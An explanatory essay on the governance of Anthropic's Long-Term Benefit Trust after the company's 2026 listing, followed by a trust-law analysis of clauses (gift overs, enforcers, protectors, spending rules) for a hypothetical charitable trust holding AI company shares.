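The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust rather than a charity, elects four of the seven directors of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. It can therefore influence what Anthropic does, but it has no claim on the company's profits and so no money to share with the public. The original design let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Since the company went public in November 2026, its founders and employees together have probably been able to overrule the trust.

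### The design Anthropic announced in 2023

A company's directors normally answer to its stockholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may also weigh the public's interest, but the public cannot make them do so. When Anthropic announced the trust, it argued that AI could do very great harm to people who have no contract with the company. It therefore wanted people without a financial stake to choose most of the directors.

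Anthropic's 2021 funding documents included an early version of the plan. In 2023 the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds and which carries the right to elect directors. The trust's five trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees now choose their successors.

John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, described how it works on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment. They can request information, though the company may withhold some of it, such as customers' confidential data. The company must notify the trustees before it takes certain major actions.

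The trust's right to elect directors grew in steps, from one of five to a majority. A clause quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* set the last step for May 2027 or eight months after the board found that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

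The lawyers described three ways to change the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could do the same until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, and the required majority would rise over time. Anthropic called this third option a "failsafe". If these terms still apply, the directors' option ended in February, and every important change now needs the stockholders' approval.

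Anthropic defended the failsafe by calling the trust an experiment. It wanted to make the arrangement hard to undo, but thought it "rare to get something like this right on the first try". Cy-près rests on a similar argument, that somebody must be able to correct a founder's mistakes. But under cy-près a judge decides, and must find a purpose reasonably close to the old one, whereas the failsafe leaves the decision to stockholders. If the trust's directors gave up profits for safety, as the design intends, stockholders might well consider that a mistake.

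### What changed when the company went public

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on October 26, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
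| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The founders' power comes from a single Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock cannot dilute the share's 50.1% of the vote. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. The founders' combined ordinary shares are roughly a tenth of the company, based on the Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares being about 5%. A founder could give away 98% of their ordinary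 shares and still have a say in the controlling vote.

Class F and Class T cover different seats. The general vote, which the founders control, elects three directors, and the trust elects the other four. Zinner notes that filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from the founders or their allies, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors, which is not a majority.

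Class F disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days. Class A holders would then control the general vote. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace it. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust should gain influence as the founders leave.

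The filing also covers what would happen if Class T disappeared or passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions specify what directors should weigh, but they would not replace the lost power to choose directors.

Because of the trust's power over the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, but they must notify the committee before each appointment, so a founder hears about it in advance.

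### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic's charter creates the Class T share and its rights, and the trust agreement governs the trustees who hold the share. A group that could not amend the charter might still take control of the share by amending the trust agreement.

The charter was hard to change even before the IPO. A critic who obtained it from the state of Delaware in 2024 found that weakening the trust's rights required a large stockholder vote and the support of at least 75% of the board. On a full board of seven, that means six directors, including at least three chosen by the trust.

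By late 2025 the required stockholder vote was either 85% of all voting stock or, with each group voting separately, 75% of the founders' shares, half of the first investors' preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. The flotation replaced these share classes with the five in the table, so the second option cannot still apply in that form.

In early October the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined a newer charter and found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes. Any power to dismantle the trust against the trustees' will therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic also had not published a separate voting agreement, which might limit whom the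 trust can appoint.

Three weeks later, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the draft prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. The new classes of stock are consistent with that conclusion. The cover page limits Class E to certain matters, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as "specified protections". Giving employees a vote on protections for the trust would be one obvious reason to create a class of stock with no claim on profits.

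Mowshowitz's one-line summary is plausible, but it leaves out what majority of employees the founders would need and whether the two groups could abolish the trust or only reverse some of its decisions. The trust agreement's amendment clause would settle both questions, but the trust's terms were still secret four days before the filing, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

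Outside investors are in a much weaker position. If the failsafe still required 85% of the general vote, including Class F, all Class A holders voting together would fall short with 49.9%. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Whatever the actual threshold is, the founders can block a change that outsiders want if it requires a majority of the general vote.

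A vote by founders and employees would give legal form to the kind of pressure that OpenAI's board faced in 2023. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that after the board dismissed Sam Altman, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic's trustees would face a similar coalition if they provoked both employees and investors. Employees might side with the trustees over a question of safety, since many joined the company because of its mission, but they would have less reason to do so if the trust's directors threatened the value of their shares.

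### Who can take the trustees to court

Delaware law lets a purpose trust's agreement name who can enforce it. The trust's lawyers wrote that this agreement names Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but they did not give the percentage or the period. Stockholders can use the failsafe because they dislike the trust's decisions, but to win an enforcement suit they would have to show that the trustees had broken the trust's terms.

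The list leaves out everyone the trust is supposed to protect. A person harmed by an Anthropic model could sue the company under ordinary law, but nothing in the published descriptions lets that person enforce the trust. An attorney general's usual authority over charities does not apply, because the trust is not charitable. State officials could sue Anthropic under consumer or nuisance law, as California's attorney general has sued OpenAI. But no official has an agreement with Anthropic like the one California has with the OpenAI Foundation, or a duty to check whether the trustees are doing their job.

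Anthropic is also poorly placed to enforce the trust. Its board would normally decide whether to sue the trustees, who elect and can remove most of the board. If the trustees became passive and reappointed directors whom the executives liked, neither the company nor its investors would have much reason to complain.

### Do the trustees have real power?

An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless*, argued that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, on terms outsiders could not inspect. The 2026 share structure partly addresses this objection, because outside investors now have little power over the trust. But the founders, who run the company the trust is meant to oversee, are probably half of the group that can overrule it.

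The trust has also been slow to use its power to choose directors. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on October 7. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, so for at least four months the trust lacked the board majority it had a right to choose. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke any tie in which he had no conflict of interest.

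Turnover among the trustees has been high. By late October only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained from the original five, and one seat was vacant. Paul Christiano, also one of the original five, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but he was not among the four trustees in October. One-year terms make it easy to replace a poor trustee, but a trustee who expects to leave soon has less time to learn how the company works and less reason to start a long fight with it.

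Defenders can point to the trustees and the directors they have chosen, who have reputations to lose and do not need Anthropic's approval. The trust's directors include Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official whom the trust apparently also elected, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called Ben Bernanke, one of the trustees, a "heavyweight" but noted that critics still questioned the structure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the flotation to put the trust under increasing pressure.

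Mowshowitz worries instead that these appointments make the trust look like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. A former central banker may be very good at spotting conflicts of interest but still have to rely on Anthropic's staff to judge whether a model is dangerous.

The defenders' better argument is that a buyer who wanted to put profit first could not take over the board by buying shares, however many were for sale. Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%, but neither stake carries a general vote. The trust and the founders together elect every director, so each protects the other from such a takeover.

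According to Popular AI's account of the prospectus, the trust has no authority over the company's daily operations or strategy. The 2023 design gave it only advance notice of certain actions, although Bilanz describes it as able to block important decisions. To stop an action, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected or replace them in time.

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", meaning the trustees. The formal rules support his view, since they give the trustees enough power to change who runs Anthropic, but nothing forces them to use it. The clearest test would be a dispute in which the trustees removed a director, or the directors they chose overruled Amodei, and the founders then decided whether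 to accept the result.

### The fund that holds the money

Anthropic keeps the money it has set aside for the public in a separate body, the Public Benefit Fund, which it announced on October 18, 2026. Bilanz reports that the fund may give to charities or support the company's mission in other ways, which is a very broad purpose. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an editorial on an automated news site, pointed out that the announcement mentioned further steps of 2% without explaining what the percentages would be measured against.

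The fund holds Class N shares, which carry no general vote. They normally become Class A shares when the fund sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Because Class A never carries more than 49.9% of the general vote, the fund could sell all its shares without weakening the founders' voting control.

But Anthropic owns the fund, which holds shares worth tens of billions of dollars, and has not yet published the fund's governance terms. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has trustees with no financial stake, but it has no money. Anthropic could combine independent oversight with substantial assets by giving the fund's shares to a charitable trust with outside trustees. An attorney general could then enforce the gift, and Anthropic's creditors could not claim the shares if the company failed.

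## Clauses that make a trust harder to rewrite, tested on an AI benefit trust

A company that gave AI shares to a charitable trust with outside trustees would still have to decide which terms to put in the deed on amendments, lawsuits and failure. Lawyers have several standard clauses for making a trust harder to change, and each has a drawback. The published plans for sharing AI wealth mention some of these clauses but are mostly still outlines.

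### What the AI proposals say

The most detailed plan is the Windfall Clause, the advance promise to share extreme profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) designed it as a binding contract in *The Windfall Clause*. A shorter paper of the same name, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), suggests rates that work like income tax brackets. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits from 0.1% to 1% of world output, 20% on profits from 1% to 10%, and 50% on profits above that. If it earned $5 trillion in a year when world output was $268 trillion, it would owe about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

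Until a company earned that much, there would be a promise but no assets. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would enforce the promise, since those courts have traditionally favoured written pledges to charity. California and New York also require proof that somebody acted on the pledge, but setting up a body to receive the money should be enough.

One of their three sketches of that body is a "Windfall Trust", with every living person as an equal beneficiary. They leave open whether it could count as charitable, which is doubtful if it pays everyone equally. To protect it from seizure, they would base it in a stable country, or set up several trusts in different countries and stop paying money into any that a government had captured.

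An organisation called the Windfall Trust, which began as a Future of Life Institute project, took up the idea. Yelizarova's project outline, *Windfall Trust*, lists possible legal forms, including a Guernsey trust, a Swiss association, a Singapore company and a waqf. It estimates that a prototype would take a year and a more sophisticated version more than five. The organisation now describes itself as a nonprofit that publishes on the economics of AI, and in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* it promises governments tools for handling economic disruption.

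The main plans of 2026 are national. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April, financed partly by AI companies, that would invest in a range of assets and pay the returns to American citizens. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that by July Sam Altman was floating the idea that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to an American fund. Funds like these depend on statutes. Yelizarova notes in *The Missing Institution* that Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money but can cut it when the state budget is short.

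### The gift over, and a park in Georgia

A deed could include a gift over, a clause that sends the whole fund to a rival charity if the trustees spend money on anything but relief of poverty. The rival then has a reason to watch the trustees and sue, and the trustees have a reason to obey the deed.

Heirs would watch even more closely, because they could keep the money for themselves. But under the Uniform Trust Code, a gift over to heirs overrides cy-près only during the trust's first 21 years. The Code gives longer protection to a settlor who is "still living", but that phrase has no clear meaning when the settlor is a company.

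A park in Macon, Georgia, shows what can happen when trust property goes back to a family. Senator Augustus Bacon's 1911 will left land to the city for a whites-only park. The city eventually let Black residents in, and some of the park's managers sued to replace the city as trustee. The city resigned and a court appointed private trustees, but in 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that the park was still subject to the Fourteenth Amendment.

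Black residents and Georgia's attorney general then asked the state courts to use cy-près to strike the racial condition. The courts refused. Bacon had written that the land must "under no circumstances" have any other use, and that the races should be "forever separate" in their social relations. The judges concluded that he would have preferred no park to an integrated one, so the trust failed and his heirs got the land. The US Supreme Court upheld the decision in *Evans v. Abney* (1970), reasoning that Black and white residents had lost the park equally. The site is now a strip mall, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day*.

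Bacon's will contained no gift over. The land went to his heirs because Georgia law returned property to the family when a trust's only purpose failed. A founder who names her heirs in a gift over chooses the same result in advance and gives them a reason to hope the trust fails. If she names a charity instead, the money still benefits the public. That charity might still sue over trivial breaches, so the deed should tie the gift over to an event that is easy to verify, such as spending more than a fixed share of the fund in one country. A judge might refuse to enforce a gift over that penalised trustees merely for asking a court for help.

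### Enforcers and protectors

An enforcer is someone the deed empowers to take the trustees to court. The Cayman Islands have had a form of trust built around this role, the STAR trust, since 1997, according to Collas Crill's *Guide to Cayman Islands STAR trusts* (2025). A STAR trust can serve people, purposes or both, so it could pay an equal worldwide dividend without having to qualify as a charity.

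Only the enforcer of a Cayman STAR trust can sue, not the beneficiaries, as Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024) explains. An enforcer facing a hard choice can ask the court to approve it in advance, under an April 2024 ruling described in Chambers' *STAR Trusts*. Peedom's *STAR enforcer* (2025) discusses an enforcer who asked the court to order beneficiaries to pay costs they had caused the trust.

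This arrangement spares the trustees from lawsuits by eight billion people, but if the enforcer is lazy or friendly with the trustees, nobody else can act. A founder could reduce this risk by having different outside bodies choose three enforcers, letting any one enforcer sue, and paying their lawyers from the fund. An American charity could add similar enforcers and keep the attorney general's oversight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's idea of "contract plaintiffs", outsiders to whom a charity's charter gives the right to inspect its work and sue its managers.

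A trust protector can act without going to court. The deed might let the protector veto amendments, dismiss trustees or move the trust to another country. But the founder might appoint herself or a friend, and so keep much of the control she appeared to give away. Giving the protector vetoes is safer than giving them the power to rewrite the deed, and it is also safer if someone outside the company chooses the next protector.

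### Moving and spreading the assets

A flight clause moves a trust to another country when a stated threat appears, such as a bill to confiscate its assets. American courts can be unsympathetic to such arrangements. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld a contempt order against a couple who had not brought money back from a trust in the Cook Islands. They argued that they could not, because the deed had removed them as trustees once an American court intervened. The judges did not believe the couple had lost control, since they were also the trust's protectors.

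Even a trust with independent trustees can't easily move shares in an American company out of reach. Delaware law treats shares in a Delaware corporation as located in Delaware, wherever their owner lives. A flight clause works better for cash and foreign investments that are already abroad. The clause has a drawback for a charity, because leaving the state may mean leaving the attorney general who enforces the trust.

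Trustees in several countries offer more protection if each group holds its own assets, because a court that took control of one group would not control the rest. But the founder would have to pay for several sets of lawyers, and courts might issue conflicting orders. If every group held shares in the same American company, a single act of Congress could still reduce the value of every group's holdings.

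Selling some of those shares and buying other assets reduces both that risk and the financial risk the Hershey trustees faced. But the public then gains less if the founder's company does better than other companies.

Spending early protects the money best, because no later court or legislature can redirect what has already paid for meals or vaccinations. If trustees sell 5% of their remaining shares each year to pay for aid, they will have sold about half the original holding after fourteen years. Yelizarova suggests that a global dividend could start with the poorest communities and build trust as it grew. People who already receive payments will also notice if the payments stop. But a trust that spends quickly will have less left if AI causes mass unemployment only decades later.

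### Narrow purposes and broad ones

Bacon's exact definition of his purpose made it easy to enforce but also caused it to fail. A trust "for the benefit of humanity" would be so broad that it could never become impossible to carry out, but its trustees could pay for almost anything, including AI research at the company that funded the trust, and claim to be following the deed.

A founder can combine a broad purpose with narrow limits. She might tell the trustees to meet the basic needs of people anywhere who cannot do so themselves, but require a minimum payout each year, ban grants to the company and cap each country's share. An enforcer can check these limits from the accounts. If a limit becomes unworkable, a court can change it without ending the trust. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a similar country limit for a windfall fund, and would stop its managers from approving grants that mainly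 benefit their own countries.

Each limit is still a prediction that may prove wrong. A flat cap of 10% per country, for example, could be too low for India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people. Tying each cap to the number of people in need would be better.

The founder should also state what she would want if her first choice failed. Bacon gave his reasons at length, and they persuaded the judges that he would have accepted no alternative. If the founder says just as clearly that she would accept a different form of aid, a judge has much less reason to end the trust.

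### One gift under two deeds

The test case is a hypothetical American AI company with a billion shares, each worth $1,000. It irrevocably gives 100 million of them, 10% of the company, to a charitable trust that pays for basic needs worldwide. If the trust spends 5% of its $100 billion a year, that is $5 billion, or about 60 cents for each person alive, so it must concentrate on those in greatest need. The trustee is in a state that follows the Uniform Trust Code.

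| Subject | Weak deed | Strong deed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Basic needs worldwide, "as the trustees think best" | Food, water, shelter and basic health care for people who lack them, with a cap for each country |
| Trustees | The company appoints and removes them | Outside bodies in several countries choose them |
| Amendments | The trustees and the company can agree on them | Only a court can change the purpose or the country caps, and a protector can veto other changes |
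| Enforcement | The attorney general and the company | The same, plus three independent enforcers with their own budget |
| Gift over | None | The fund goes to a named relief charity if the trustees break a country cap without a court's permission |
| Investments | The trustees keep the company's shares | The trustees gradually sell half the shares and buy other assets |

### The founders want the votes back

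Ten years later, the founders are fighting for control of the company and want the votes attached to the trust's shares. The gift was irrevocable, so neither they nor the company can take the shares back. The company is the settlor, so the founders' only rights over the trust come through their influence on the company's board.

Under the weak deed, that influence is probably enough for the founders to get their way. The company replaces the trustees with the founders' friends, who either let the founders vote the shares or sell them back to the company. A sale at a fair price might well be lawful, but it would leave the trust with $100 billion in cash and no share in the company's later growth. Trustees who handed over the votes for nothing would breach their duty, but the company would be very unlikely to sue them, so the attorney general would have to discover the deal and object.

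Under the strong deed, the company cannot dismiss the trustees. The founders could still approach the trustees directly, but they would probably lose, because the trustees would have no reason to give away votes and any of the three enforcers could ask a judge to stop them.

A simpler defence is to give the trust non-voting shares. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend this for donated equity, partly because large voting stakes are hard to sell. The founders would then have little reason to attack the trust, but the trustees could not vote against a plan that reduced the value of the trust's shares.

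### A trustee wants to help one country

Suppose instead that AI has put many people in the United States out of work, and a trustee wants to spend all the money there. Under the weak deed, the trustee might argue that "as the trustees think best" already allows this, and ask a judge to confirm it. The word "worldwide" is a good argument against the plan, but somebody has to make it in court. The attorney general and the company might have little reason to, since the change would benefit the attorney general's voters and might help the company's reputation. People in poor countries would probably have no standing, so the judge might hear only one side and could easily agree.

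The trustee would have a much harder case under the strong deed. Cy-près should not be available, because the trust can still feed hungry people in many countries and, as in the Buck case, a supposedly better use of the money is not enough to justify a change. The trustee could also ask for deviation, arguing that the country caps are administrative and that nobody expected so much unemployment in America. But the deed treats the caps as part of the purpose, and the enforcers would be in court to say so. The judge would probably refuse, or at most raise the American cap in proportion to the new need.

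If the United States banned payments to a particular country, no deed could make an American trustee send money there. The strong deed would let the trustees help people elsewhere until the ban ended.

### Congress wants the shares

Congress would normally have to pay about $100 billion to seize the shares outright, so a tax is the greater danger.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which went to the Senate Finance Committee in June (BillTrack50, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026), illustrates the problem. It would tax the company, not its shareholders. According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, which criticises the bill, the company would have to issue as many new shares as it already had and give them to the Treasury, whatever its bylaws required. The trust would still own 100 million shares, but the total would double to two billion, so its stake would fall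 from 10% to 5%. If the company's total value did not change, the value of that stake would fall from $100 billion to $50 billion.

The trust's own tax exemption would not help, because the company pays the tax. A gift over or an enforcer would not help either, because the trustees would have broken no term of the deed. Moving the trust to the Cayman Islands would leave it holding shares in the same company. The company could not easily escape the tax by moving abroad. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a tax that also covers companies that leave but keep their American managers or most of their shareholders.

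The company would have to challenge the tax in court, while the trustees could lobby against it. The trustees would have few allies, because most of the people they help cannot vote in American elections. Lawmakers could also offer voters a payment. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates this payment at more than $1,000 for everyone in America.

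The trust loses about $50 billion under the weak deed. Under the strong deed it loses about $25 billion if the trustees have already sold half the shares and bought assets that the tax doesn't reach. Of the strong deed's terms, only the one on selling early would reduce the loss.

### When the company itself takes the value

In the hardest case, the trustees are honest and the deed is sound, but the company reduces the value of the shares or the promise that the trustees hold. It could do this by issuing more shares, moving its profits elsewhere or refusing to obey a court.

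New shares do no immediate harm if investors pay a fair price for them. If the company sells a billion new shares at $1,000 each, the trust owns 5% of a company worth twice as much. But if it sells them to the founders for $500 each, the company is worth $1.5 trillion, each share is worth $750, and the trust has lost $25 billion.

Trust law requires the trustees to protect the fund, so they may have to sue as shareholders. Whether they win depends on company law. The deed binds the trustees but not the company, so protection against dilution has to be in the company's charter or in a separate contract. A right to buy a proportionate part of every new share issue is common, but in a sale that raises $500 billion, the trust would need $50 billion to keep its 10% stake. A right to free shares would remove the need for that money, but new investors would pay less for their shares.

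O'Keefe and colleagues take the opposite approach to donated equity. They worry that investors will avoid companies that have promised away their profits, so they suggest letting those companies issue preferred shares that rank ahead of the public's claim. This would help the companies raise money, but they could issue so many preferred shares that little would be left for the public.

Profits are even easier to move than ownership. Yelizarova writes that "Profits are pliable", considers the original Windfall Clause insufficient for this reason, and argues that equity is harder to evade. O'Keefe and colleagues address some obvious ways to evade the clause. The contract can count the profits of the parent company and all its subsidiaries, and a company can't lawfully pay dividends out of money it needs to meet its debts, including what it owes under the clause.

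They also argue that a company would gain nothing by selling its AI systems to a buyer that had not signed, because the sale price would count as profit. In their simplified example, the company owes two-thirds of the systems' value under the clause. If the systems are worth $3 trillion, the shareholders keep $1 trillion, and selling for less would leave them worse off. This assumes that the buyer has different owners. If the same shareholders owned the buyer and it paid $1.5 trillion, they would keep $0.5 trillion of the price and gain another $1.5 trillion by getting the systems at half their value. Their total would be $2 trillion, twice what they would keep from a sale at full value to an unrelated buyer.

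Owning shares doesn't fully solve this problem, since the trust could be left with 10% of an empty company. Company law lets minority shareholders challenge a sale like this, but the trustees would first have to find out about it. A contract could give them a right to inspect the accounts and could bind any company that took over the models. *England & Wales & Windfalls* points out that a developer could shop around for the most suitable governing law, which might make a clause easier to write. But the developer could also look for a law that made the clause easier to escape.

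Trust law cannot protect a trust from a company powerful enough to ignore a judgment. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company earning windfall profits would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay the other side's lawyers, and giving the public's representatives access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures would help against a company that fought hard but eventually obeyed. If the company never obeyed, the trustees would still have whatever they had already moved from its shares into other assets, provided the company could not reach those too.
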